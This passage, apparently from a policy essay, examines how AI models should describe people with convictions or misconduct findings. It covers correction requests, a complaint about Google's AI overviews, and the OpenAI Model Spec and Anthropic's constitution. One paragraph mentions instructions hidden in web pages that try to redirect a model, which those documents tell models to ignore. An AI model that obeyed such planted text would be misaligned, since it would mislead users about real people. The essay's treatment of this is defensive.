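| "The court didn't find fraud" | The ruling itself | Correct the wording |
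| "An appeal court cleared me" | The court's own records | Put the reversal first |
| "The committee was wrong" | Whether the answer attributes the finding and includes the denial | Add whatever is missing and keep the finding |

Under the last row, someone whose denial was missing can have it added within a day, and the user has half a sentence more to read. The English rule that withdraws protection from publishers who refuse to publish a reasonable reply works in much the same way. If the letter includes a new document that others can check, the company should look at it too, but it shouldn't announce its own verdict on the case.

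Private people need more care than this, because they don't have to prove malice. If a dentist sends a company the licensing board's letter withdrawing a suspension and gets no answer for a month, the dentist would have a good argument that the company was careless. A short deadline for checking the board's register would protect both the dentist and the company.

Keene's amended complaint also shows why deleting one sentence isn't enough. He says Google apologised after each of his three complaints in 2025, but he alleges new errors as late as September 2026. The Munich judges granted the injunction even though the original overviews had already disappeared, because nothing ruled out their return. A developer can reduce this risk by making the assistant open the record before it describes anyone's conviction. Blocking Keene's name would work too, but it would hide his pardon and his work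 for the FBI.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revises often. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026.

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec told models to take an objective point of view on contested claims by default. Models were to describe significant views fairly, particularly those supported by reliable sources, without giving undue weight to poorly supported ones. This is very close to Wikipedia's approach. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on every side. It calls for balance where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and for plain statements where the evidence is clear. It also says Claude should follow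 the evidence even if that means disagreeing with experts, which is closer to the view that an assistant should weigh the evidence itself.

Neither document seems to explain how a formal finding affects whether evidence counts as "clear" or "ambiguous". Two university committees found against Gino, but she answered in detail, and a model has to guess which label applies. A model that treats every published dispute as ambiguous would give Wright far too much credit. One that readily disagrees with experts might declare Gino innocent or guilty based on its own reading of a spreadsheet.

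Both companies tell their models not to obey instructions hidden in web pages or documents. A hidden instruction to ignore someone's conviction should therefore have no effect. Anthropic also asks Claude to be sceptical of low-quality websites. But Gino's website is well written and contains no hidden instructions, and the promotional sites about Anil Potti seem to have been accurate. The problem with such pages is who wrote them and what they leave out. Neither company's document has a specific rule for material from an interested party, or for a claim that appears on many pages but comes from a single source.

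The Model Spec required models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about private people, even if it was available online, and to judge what counts as private partly by context. Models could give information about public figures that was generally public. Anthropic lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh against others. A model could use either rule to leave out a 26-year-old shoplifting fine, but neither specifies how the age and seriousness of the offence and the person's current job should affect the decision. The rules also don't cover the dentist, who is a private person with a public disciplinary record.

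The two documents are also of little use to someone who wants to complain, because they guide the model rather than the company's staff. A company could publish a separate rule on how it describes findings and handles letters about them. That rule would be useful evidence in an English court of what the company believed when its assistant gave the answer, and someone in Grybniak's position could quote it when asking for a correction.
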